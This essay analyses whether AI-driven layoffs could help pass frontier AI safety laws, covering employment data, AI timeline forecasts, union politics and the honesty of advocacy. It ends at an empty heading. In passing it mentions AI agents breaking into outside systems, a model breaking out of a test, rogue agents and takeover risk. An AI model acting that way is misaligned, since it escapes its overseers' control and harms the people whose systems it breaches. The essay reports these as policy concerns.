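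Suppose a safety organization persuades a senator to cite a wave of layoffs as the reason to pass a frontier safety law, and the jobs return a year later. The senator has repeated a false claim in public and has reason to avoid the organization that supplied it. Opponents can quote the speech whenever the organization testifies. The bill also loses its stated justification, even if the case for testing models for biological weapons risk is as strong as before. American politicians went through something similar in the 1960s, when a scare about automation faded as unemployment fell.

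A wrong employment forecast could also damage an organization's credibility on claims unrelated to jobs. Few legislators can check for themselves whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so they rely on the judgment of whoever tells them. They can check an employment forecast by waiting, and if it turns out to be wrong, they have some reason to doubt what the same organization says about weapons. Audiences would also be more skeptical about a later wave of layoffs that AI really did cause.

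No study has measured how much citing doubtful economic figures harms AI safety groups, and the harm may be smaller than it sounds. Politicians often repeat such figures without consequence, and a labor union that overstated AI's role in a layoff could say it was defending its members. A safety organization has less protection because it has few voters or donations to offer a legislator, and much of its influence depends on a reputation for being right about technical matters.

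The following table compares the three signals as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Revenue | Layoffs | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest US figure | OpenAI: about $50 billion, annualized | 20,992 planned cuts attributed to AI in November | Up 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, before revision |
| Publisher | Companies, or reporters with unnamed sources | Challenger; state labor departments for notices | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
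| Frequency | Quarterly if listed, otherwise irregular | Monthly; notices as employers file them | Quarterly |
| Revision | Irregular, sometimes very large | Little sign of any | Routine, sometimes large |
| Isolating AI's part | Easy for AI developers | Depends on employers' word | Possible only by estimate |
| Who may shape the message | Companies seeking investors | Employers explaining their cuts | Opponents of regulation, supporters of lower interest rates |
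| Political use | Mainly as something to tax | As evidence of harm to workers | Mainly as good news |

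## Would the window open in time?

Based on the delays seen so far, a law prompted by AI's effect on jobs might take effect about six years after AI becomes able to do those jobs, though more than half of that estimate is assumption. Some serious forecasters expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, in which case six years would be quick enough. Others expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, which would make six years much too slow.

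### From a new capability to a law in force

After a new capability appears, firms have to adopt it and hire fewer people as a result. Statistics then have to show the drop in hiring, the public has to notice it, and legislators have to pass a law, which may not take effect for months.

The best data on adoption come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), reports that 3.7 percent of businesses had recently used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 percent. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, so later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, use rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's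 AI use, every two weeks*. Use is much higher among firms with at least 250 employees, at 40.7 percent, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

Using AI seldom changes the size of a workforce quickly. In the bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of respondents said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Those reporting a change were about evenly split between increases and cuts. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but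 they averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

Young workers may have felt the effect sooner. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese article on young people's job prospects, reports that the employment gap measured at Stanford between young people in AI-exposed jobs and their peers widened from about 15 percent in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, to 19 percent in June 2026. Part of the gap opened before generative AI had spread widely, so 32 months is only a rough measure of how long AI took to affect hiring.

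Publication causes the shortest delay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), dated November 13, used payroll records through September 2025. Its revision of August 12, 2026 used records through June. Each version came out about six weeks after its data ended. But a change has to be large before anyone can distinguish it from ordinary fluctuations. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) suggest that 2026 might be the first year in which AI use at work was common enough to have a detectable effect on new graduates. They found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment that summer, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

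Nobody has measured how long the public takes to notice. People worried about AI and jobs before the data showed any effect, but a year after the Stanford paper of November 2025, few of them ranked AI among their top concerns. A year is therefore a reasonable guess, though the delay may be longer.

The time legislators need is also an assumption. Congress passed a gun law about a month after the Uvalde shooting, while the first bills on AI and jobs had gone a year without passing. California's rule on disclosing AI's part in layoffs was set to take effect nine months after it was signed. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act, one of the strong bills of December 2026, would take effect after 18 months.

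| Delay | Basis | Worked example | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI and hire fewer people | Observed among young US workers in the worked example, assumed in the fast case | 32 months | 12 months |
| Statistics show it | Observed, rounded up | 2 months | 2 months |
| The public notices | Assumption | 12 months | 1 month |
| Legislators pass a law | Assumption | 12 months | 1 month |
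| The law takes effect | Assumption, based on one draft bill and one state law | 18 months | 9 months |
| **Total** | | **76 months** | **25 months** |

The worked example starts with ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 and ends in March 2029. If a model released in December 2026 met the same delays, the law would take effect in April 2033. In the fast case, firms that already pay for AI switch to the new model and cut hiring within a year, and Congress reacts as quickly as it did after Uvalde. The law would then take effect in January 2029.

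A prepared proposal can shorten only the last two delays, which make up 30 of the 76 months. The first 34 months pass before an advocate has a figure to quote. When a law's duties begin matters more here than the speed of drafting. Applying the most urgent duties in the worked example as soon as the president signed the bill would save 18 months, more than the time allowed for passing it.

### What the forecasts predict

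Forecasters of AI progress use different milestones, so a gap of decades between their dates partly reflects what they are predicting.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, moved its predicted dates much closer in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on it than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

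The main reason for the change was evidence from inside Anthropic. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there examining internal data and interviewing staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with AI responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

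The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a lot. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher sooner than any of his coauthors, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group's model had put the chance of the speedup that METR's report implied at less than 4 percent. Earlier in the year, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, the automation of software engineering at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates could move later again, but an advocate can't plan on that.

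Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation, despite expecting that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

The latest dates come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most panelists would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts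 and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The experts gave a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier.

The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before METR's visit to Anthropic, and was already underestimating the pace of progress on at least one measure. Its experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

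| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Would a law prompted by a December 2026 model come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace the best AI researchers | Likely 2027 | No, not even in the fast case |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No, if it arrives by then |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Yes, by about 7 years |
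| LEAP superforecasters | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2047, if before 2100 | Yes, by about 14 years |
| LEAP experts | Same as above | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Yes, by about 17 years |

### If AI speeds up research first

An AI developer can use a new model for its own research before selling it to anyone, and its staff already know how to work with the technology. AI companies also employ too few people for changes in their work to affect national employment figures. The most dangerous models could therefore arrive while the job market still looks normal.

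Events in 2026 fit this description quite well. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in the same year that nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs. People watching revenue might have missed the acceleration too, because a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers earns nothing from selling it. METR noticed the acceleration by going inside the company, and Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further gains in speed over the next year.

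Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that once AI can do AI research as well as the best humans, it will fit so much progress into a single year that it will soon match the best experts in every field. Patel expects this by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to ensure that a superhuman AI researcher has the goals its developers intend, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Both dangers would exist before an ordinary employer had bought the system.

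Some estimates leave even less time. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees a meaningful risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. The fast case in the table takes 25 months.

Research could also come first under a much slower forecast. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs by 2034. His median estimate is that it will then take another ten years for AI to actually do even half of those jobs, because of regulation and the work of fitting AI into organizations. But he expects, again as a median, that AI will be smarter than top human geniuses in most fields only four years after it is able to do the jobs. So in most of the futures Alexander considers likely, superhuman AI arrives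 before ordinary AI has finished spreading.

That comparison somewhat overstates the problem for economic signals. Voters would complain about layoffs before AI did half of all knowledge work, and a much smaller loss of jobs could start a political reaction. Alexander also estimates the time from AI that can do most knowledge jobs to the point where humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The median is ten years, which is longer than in the worked example, but there is a 25 percent chance of less than three years. If the time is that short, only something close to the fast case would help.

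### If ordinary jobs go first

The opposing case starts from doubts that AI research can accelerate far ahead of the rest of the economy. For that to happen, better AI would have to keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, and each improvement would have to make the next one easier. Erdil told Patel that current evidence doesn't justify much confidence in such a loop, and put the chance of one in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. METR's evidence leaves room for this doubt because much of it concerns tasks with clear answers.

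Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI's effects to resemble those of earlier technologies unless something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Employers would still have to decide what to delegate to AI and reorganize their staff. On this view, job losses would accumulate over years, visible to statisticians and voters, and a law that took effect in 2033 would come well before full automation.

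Even then, economic signals would give good warning only of dangers that grow with automation. AI agents were already breaking into outside systems in 2026, when only about a quarter of American businesses used AI.

The disagreement about the order of events is smaller than the forecast dates suggest. Patel reports that Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo sees a chance of more than 50 percent. Both think even the lower figure is high enough to require a serious plan. If Erdil's estimate is right, a law prompted by layoffs would still have about a one in five chance of coming too late.

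### Could job losses build too gradually to be noticed?

Even if ordinary jobs go first, there may never be a month when everyone notices the losses. Leicht makes this objection in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay criticizing advocates who expect a future shock to make their proposals popular. AI's effect on work might be "slow, lagging and steady." Consulting and software firms would hire slightly fewer people each year, new companies would create slightly fewer jobs, and no region would empty out as some did in the 19th century. By the time enough people had suffered to form a political force, it would be too late for a law to prevent the damage. Leicht concludes that people working on these effects might never get a better policy window than the current one.

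The data from 2026 support this description. The Stanford gap grew by about four percentage points in 11 months, which is serious for the young people affected but too slow to make news in any one month. 冷眸 describes a company quietly hiring three graduates instead of five or canceling its campus recruitment. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reports that even Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford research, sees "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction."

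Few workers think AI has taken their jobs. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 Americans that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI. The question would miss graduates who couldn't find a first job.

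Even a slow rise in unemployment can lose a president votes, however, and an election gives people a fixed date on which to act on a grievance that built up over years. In Free Systems, Hall sets the threshold for a backlash at a two-point rise in unemployment blamed on AI. He admits that the figure is arbitrary, but argues that such a rise could lose the president's party enough votes to have reversed Donald Trump's victory in 2024.

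The weakness of this reply is that unemployment could take too long to rise by two points. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years. If everyone affected kept looking for work and found none, unemployment would rise by about 0.7 points, and at that rate a two-point rise would take more than eight years. Job losses would have to come more than four times as fast for unemployment to rise two points between December 2026 and the presidential election of November 2028.

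Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute don't expect that either. According to Free Systems, they forecast unemployment of around 5 percent, and 6 percent in 2030 even if AI progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, they expect a larger fall in the share of adults who are working or looking for work. Someone who gives up looking no longer counts as unemployed, so AI could push many people out of work while the unemployment rate stayed below Hall's threshold.

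Leicht also argues that the first AI shock will influence politics more than later ones, because parties will have taken positions and written bills by the time the later ones come. The break-ins of 2026 may have been that first shock. If so, Congress would already have frontier safety bills to consider when a later wave of layoffs came, but its members would have made up their minds about those bills.

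## Does concern about jobs help pass safety laws?

Even if layoffs alarm legislators early enough to matter, testing a model for its ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't give people who have lost their jobs the income and other work they need. A model could pass every safety test and still replace thousands of accountants. Employers might even adopt it faster because it was reliable. If a model failed and its developer had to hold it back, some people would keep their jobs longer, but only as a side effect.

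Congress also separates jobs from AI safety, in its committees as well as its bills. In the Senate, the Finance Committee handles unemployment insurance, while the Commerce Committee handles most technology bills. Concern about jobs would therefore have to help a safety law indirectly, by drawing attention to AI or bringing in allies.

### From a narrow grievance to a broad law

Legislators who have to answer voters' questions about AI assign staff to the subject, hold hearings and meet people with proposals. Some of those people can then explain dangers that the voters didn't ask about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs and other everyday harms may be how extinction risk gets onto the agenda. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that these worries are "symptoms" of unaccountable investors and executives gathering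 too much power, which would give laid-off workers and safety advocates the same opponent.

Bernie Sanders is the best individual example. He has campaigned for workers against large corporations for decades, and in September 2026 he introduced one of the most drastic safety bills yet. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). His example shows that a politician whose first concern is workers can come to support frontier safety law. But in February he had also met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk, who made their argument to him in person.

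Britain's Online Safety Act shows how a broad law can follow a specific harm. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father, Ian Russell, spoke publicly about her death in January 2019, and that April the government published plans for a regulator. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content." The Act, which became law in October 2023, requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of many kinds of illegal content, including terrorism and fraud, and to protect children from other harmful material. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine platforms up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue.

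The Act's scope has also kept expanding. In 2026 the government moved to extend it to AI chatbots, after people had used the chatbot Grok to make intimate images of others without their consent. Once a regulator exists, adding a harm to its duties is easier than passing a new law. A law on AI and work might expand in the same way, first requiring reports on layoffs and later on dangerous capabilities.

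However, the government had already published a strategy on internet safety in October 2017, the month before Molly died, and ministers were also under pressure over terrorism and child abuse. Her case strengthened a project that was already underway. Even so, almost five years passed between her father's first interviews and the Act, and the duties to protect children took effect only in July 2025.

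A bigger difference is that the grievance and the law concerned the same companies. Platforms had recommended the material to Molly, and a duty to control what they recommend also covers other kinds of content. In a layoff, the employer makes the decision, and the AI developer has only sold the employer a tool. A law about layoffs would more naturally expand into rules on how employers use AI to hire, monitor and dismiss people than into safety rules for AI developers.

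The deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots are a closer parallel, because the complaint is about the developer's own product, which a law could require the developer to test before release. But concern about these deaths may still not lead to laws on frontier safety. While Britain was expanding the Online Safety Act to cover chatbots, its promised bill on the most powerful models stalled.

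An advocacy group can attach its proposal to a new problem, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do, without waiting for a law to expand. In *Surfing for Problems* (2009), the political scientist Jessica Boscarino found that American environmental groups kept promoting sustainable forestry but linked it to whichever problem was prominent at the time. A safety group could likewise present model testing as an answer to cyberattacks one year and to layoffs the next.

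Boscarino's study explains how groups choose their arguments, but it doesn't show that the choice gets laws passed. The tactic also suited forestry unusually well. Leaving more trees standing can protect wildlife and keep soil out of rivers, so the groups could switch from one benefit to the other without making a false promise. Testing AI models is relevant to cyberattacks, but it does little for people who have been laid off.

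### Who would speak for workers

Leicht expects safety groups to be left out of a debate about jobs. *Against Wake-Up Calls* predicts that when unemployment rises, politicians will turn to unions, employers and others who regularly work on labor policy. Many of them will distrust people who work on frontier AI, and some will hold those people partly responsible for the technology that is putting workers out of a job.

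Much of what happened in 2026 fits this prediction. In *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, Senator Mark Kelly's office describes a letter asking the administration to include unions, workers and workforce experts in making AI policy. Ryan (2026) reports in *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, found that workers trust unions more than either party to push for AI policies that protect them. The federation has an interest in that result, but even without a poll, a politician looking for a credible ally on layoffs would probably reach the same conclusion.

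Unions already have their own policy demands. A week after the midterms, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler set out labor's priorities for the new Congress, led by a law to make organizing easier and by a higher minimum wage. *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* (Gruenberg, 2026) quotes her demands on AI, which began "No robot bosses. No spying bosses." She also wanted workers to share in the wealth. The federation's technology institute and three other organizations produced a series of policy briefs that starts with unemployment insurance and goes on to bargaining rights, the subject of the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*.

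The AI safety and labor movements even use the word "safety" differently. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* promotes "AI Safety Guardrails," meaning protections for workers' jobs, rights and freedoms. A safety group and a union could both endorse "strong AI safety laws" and not discover until they start drafting that they want different laws.

Some labor leaders want frontier AI safety laws. In an AFL-CIO press release, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, went much further on December 1, 2026. *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026) called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks, until independently verified safeguards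 are in place, and for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities.

Weingarten's statement is strong evidence that unions can be allies, but weak evidence that layoffs would win them over. She mentions workers' economic security, but her main reasons are that AI is outpacing people's ability to control it and that some of the people building it are warning of danger. In September she had cited rogue AI agents, calling them "no longer the stuff of science fiction," according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. The break-ins and the warnings from AI company staff seem to have moved her as they moved legislators. A safety group that waited for unemployment to rise before talking to the teachers' union would have missed the chance to work with her.

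Safety advocates have already tried allying with a union in California. Leicht recalls in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that they sought support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most expensive AI models. The union backed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Twelve days earlier, he had signed two other union-backed bills that restricted the use of AI replicas of performers, so he could please actors without signing SB 1047.

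### Unions on both sides of the AI boom

AI threatens some union members' jobs and creates work for others. Data centers need electricians, plumbers and carpenters. Construction of other private nonresidential buildings fell by nearly 8 percent in the year to June 2026, but *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July. One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices. Construction unions have fought state and national proposals to stop building data centers, and in March a coalition of 14 such unions announced a training partnership with OpenAI.

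This division affects what labor can say as a movement. According to Mills Rodrigo, national labor leaders have been reluctant to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose data centers near them. Even Weingarten's union, which trains teachers to use AI with money and help from AI companies, declined to support a national moratorium on new data centers.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Congress passed in early December 2026, shows how a promise of jobs can work against limits on AI. It speeds up environmental reviews and other permits for construction. Boilermakers Union (2026) welcomed it because it would create work for skilled trades. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), from a site that campaigns on climate policy, reports objections from two other unions: the dockworkers' union said the law would let developers build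 data centers on public land, and the flight attendants' union complained that the AI lobby was among its biggest supporters. *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (AI Now Institute, 2026), from a research group critical of the industry, said the bill would override some of the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies.

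Spaulding (2026) reports in *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* that the act then went to President Trump. It covers pipelines and power lines as well as data centers, so AI was only one reason to vote for it. Still, Congress had passed none of the bills that responded to AI's threat to jobs, but in the weeks after an election in which voters had turned against data centers, it passed a law that promised construction jobs and would help the AI industry expand.

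### Easier to block a law than to write one

Groups with different worries have worked together well to stop laws they all disliked. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht writes in *Seductive Salience* that opponents of such bans ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear extinction. These groups only had to agree that they opposed the bans, but a coalition that wants to pass a law has to agree on its text.

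Labor and AI safety groups may still share an interest in protecting states' power to regulate AI. Union leaders criticized Trump's 2026 proposals partly because they asked Congress to overturn state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

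That draft also shows how the allies could disagree. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, yet Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) listed unions among the draft's critics. Republican negotiators have repeatedly wanted a federal law to replace state ones. If they offered strong testing rules in return, a safety group might accept, while a union that relied on California's workplace laws would have good reason to refuse.

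A pause in AI development would be even harder to agree on. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Leicht argued that 10 percent unemployment would lead people to demand that businesses stop using AI, rather than that developers stop building it. AI developers could then use their computing power for internal research and keep making better models. People worried about jobs could accept that outcome, but it might be worse than no law at all for people worried about losing control of AI.

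McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that safety advocates who stay out of the coalition will have no say in the text. This is persuasive for a group that has no other way to influence the law, but less so for one that already advises legislators of both parties and could lose that access. Leicht worries that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will drop extinction risk in the final bargaining. The SB 1047 veto is a small example of this, although the AI industry also lobbied hard against the bill.

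### The first framing and weak ideas

The US government's arrangements for new models are already an example of Leicht's view that the first shock counts most. He told ChinaTalk that they focus too heavily on cyberattacks because the alarm began with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Officials want defenders to get a model before the public does so that defenders can fix the weaknesses it finds. This makes sense for software but would not work for a model that was good at designing pathogens, since nobody could develop and stockpile vaccines against all of them before the model's release.

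Alarm about one danger produced rules that fit another badly, so alarm about jobs would probably produce rules that fit even worse. Officials might put their labor department in charge of AI, define risk as job displacement and measure success by employment. A safety group would later have to persuade them to change a system they had just built. However, framings do change. More surprises followed Mythos in 2026, and by December legislators were proposing evaluations that went well beyond hacking.

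Leicht also fears that poor ideas will fill any gap experts leave, and expects politicians to reuse what they already favor. Allies of unions could propose limits on automation like those at American ports, opponents of big technology companies could propose breaking them up, and supporters of tariffs could propose more tariffs. Professions with strong lobbies might win laws reserving their work for humans. Each of these would let a politician claim to have dealt with AI without making a dangerous model safer.

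Rough drafting may be especially harmful in frontier safety laws. Strict rules that apply only to released models could encourage developers to keep their best models for internal use, where outsiders know less about them. Leicht would therefore keep frontier safety rules out of public debate where possible and have experts settle them by compromise. He admits that this delays the public's say, an objection that troubles him. His approach was also too late to try by the end of 2026, when exit polls included questions about AI and a teachers' union was calling for a pause.

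### Jobs as a party issue

A safety bill needs votes from both parties. Even in the new Senate, Democrats will be four votes short of what most bills need, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers.

Leicht gives several reasons why jobs might divide the parties. Democrats can easily fit layoffs into their existing argument against big corporations. Republicans have governed during the AI boom and welcomed its executives to the White House, so voters might not believe them if they campaigned against AI. The workers most exposed to AI are young, urban and white-collar, a group that leans Democratic, while data center construction often employs people Republicans want to win over. Republicans could therefore describe AI as a trade-off that favors blue-collar workers. Leicht concludes that it is a mistake to count on job losses to produce support for strong AI regulation.

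The 2026 record partly supports this. According to *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform* (McIntosh, 2026), Republican support for jobs bills shrank as the bills became more expensive, and most Democrats voted against the permitting law. But some Republicans, such as Hawley and Banks, have backed jobs bills, and layoffs in conservative districts could lead more Republicans to do the same.

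If a safety group spends a year campaigning with Democrats for a tax on AI companies, a Republican who might have supported testing for biological weapons risk has reason to see the testing as part of the same program. A separate bill with a Republican sponsor would be safer. But a group that stays out of party politics may find no one willing to work on its proposal, because the proposal serves neither party's main message.

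### Which safety rules fit a debate about jobs?

Some AI safety rules would also help people who are worried about their jobs, but others have almost nothing to do with jobs. The ratings below are judgments based on what each rule would do for workers and what unions and legislators have asked for.

| Provision | Fit with a jobs debate | Use against dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Good | Considerable, if it covers unreleased models |
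| Incident reporting | Fair | Considerable, if it covers developers' own tests |
| Independent audits | Fair | Considerable, if auditors test for dangerous abilities |
| Liability | Poor for layoffs, better for unfair dismissals | Depends on whether developers are liable |
| Limits on deployment | Very good | Small, possibly negative |
| Data-center moratoria | Mixed, because unions disagree | Uncertain |
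| Security rules | Poor | Large against theft |
| Limits on training | Poor | Potentially large, but hard to design |

Disclosure is the most promising overlap. Companies that sell AI hold much of the best information about how businesses use it. Leicht points out in ChinaTalk that records of what customers ask models to do lag less than employment figures, and can show whether AI is helping workers or taking over whole jobs. A legislator who wants to anticipate layoffs also has reason to ask what unreleased models can do. Developers could report this to the government along with how much of their own research they have automated, which matters a great deal for safety. But if a law only required employers to report past layoffs, the government would learn nothing from those reports about unreleased models.

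Incident reporting works as a joint demand if the law defines an incident broadly. Unions would want reports when software wrongly fires someone or causes an injury, while safety groups would want them when a model breaks out of a test. One office could receive both kinds of report, but they would come from different companies and need different investigators. Protection for employees who report dangers is a more natural joint demand, since unions already defend such workers and AI company staff were among the first to warn of dangers in 2026.

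Independent audits are similar. The teachers' union already requires AI companies that want their products in classrooms to accept independently certified commitments on privacy and safety, and Weingarten cites this as a model for the wider industry. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for meaningful enforcement and for workers to have a say in research and development as well as in how employers use the product. A law could give auditors a right of access and penalize companies that mislead them. But someone who can check hiring software for bias can't necessarily test a model for its knowledge of pathogens, so a single law would still need separate standards.

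Liability, the duty to pay for harm, does little about ordinary layoffs because in most of the United States an employer may legally replace a worker with software. A worker dismissed because of a faulty or discriminatory system might have a claim, but usually against the employer. Advocates would have to argue separately for making developers pay for a catastrophe, since that is a different rule with different defendants.

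Limits on deployment address concern about jobs most directly. A rule that a human must approve dismissals, or that only a person may do a certain job, protects workers as soon as it takes effect. It would also reduce some risks from AI agents that act without supervision. But it does not restrict how AI developers train their models or use them internally, and it may make internal use more attractive by blocking some sales.

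A moratorium on data centers appeals to residents and some unions but takes work away from members of other unions. It could slow the growth of the computing power available to AI developers, which might give safety research time to catch up, but it doesn't require any testing. Developers could also respond by building data centers abroad or devoting more of their existing computers to research.

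Security rules protect a model from theft, and a stolen model costs few American workers their jobs. An advocate could say that theft helps foreign competitors, but legislators who work on defense or China can be persuaded without an argument about jobs. Limits on training are even further from what unions generally ask for. Workers who expect the next model to replace them have a reason to oppose building it, but most proposals to protect them address how it is used. Weingarten's call for a pause rests mainly on catastrophic risk.

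The rules that fit best therefore tend to do the least about dangerous models. Disclosure is the main exception, and audits could be another with the right standards. Bargaining with a union over a joint bill would go better if the safety group said early which provisions it won't give up.

### Is it honest to cite layoffs for a safety bill?

Layoffs can be evidence for a safety bill even if the bill wouldn't prevent them. Suppose an insurer replaces 2,000 claims handlers, and there is good evidence that AI now does their work. An advocate could fairly tell a committee that the technology has become powerful faster than the government expected, that officials learned of it from a press release, and that developers should have to report new capabilities so that officials aren't surprised again. Listeners can check each step of this argument, and the bill would do what the advocate promised.

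It would be misleading for an advocate to say, "Two thousand people have lost their jobs, so pass this bill to protect workers," if the bill only required tests for biological weapons risk. Even if the layoffs were real, listeners would believe that the law would save jobs, and the advocate would know that it wouldn't. Advocates can check a message like this by asking whether the laid-off workers would feel cheated if they read the bill.

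Even the fair version requires care with the evidence. Software that processes insurance claims may have no dangerous abilities, so its success doesn't show that a model could help with an attack. The insurer might also have cut the jobs for other reasons. Leicht predicts that once AI job losses become a prominent issue, people will blame AI for unemployment from any source. Advocates could then benefit from a false belief without stating it. If a senator asks whether AI caused a rise in unemployment and the honest answer is "probably only a little," a group that changes the subject misleads the senator.

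If a bill both expands unemployment benefits and requires safety tests, an advocate can fairly cite layoffs as a reason to pass the whole bill, as long as the benefits are a serious part of it. If the sponsors drop the benefits in negotiations, layoffs are no longer a fair argument for the bill.

The same standard applies to motives. A group that worries mostly about extinction can sincerely care about layoffs too, and nobody expects an advocate to rank every concern. But a union that endorses a campaign is entitled to know what its partner wants most and what the partner would give up to get it. A safety group that would give up state workplace protections in return for a federal testing law should tell the union before asking for its support.

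## What happened to proposals prepared before earlier windows?

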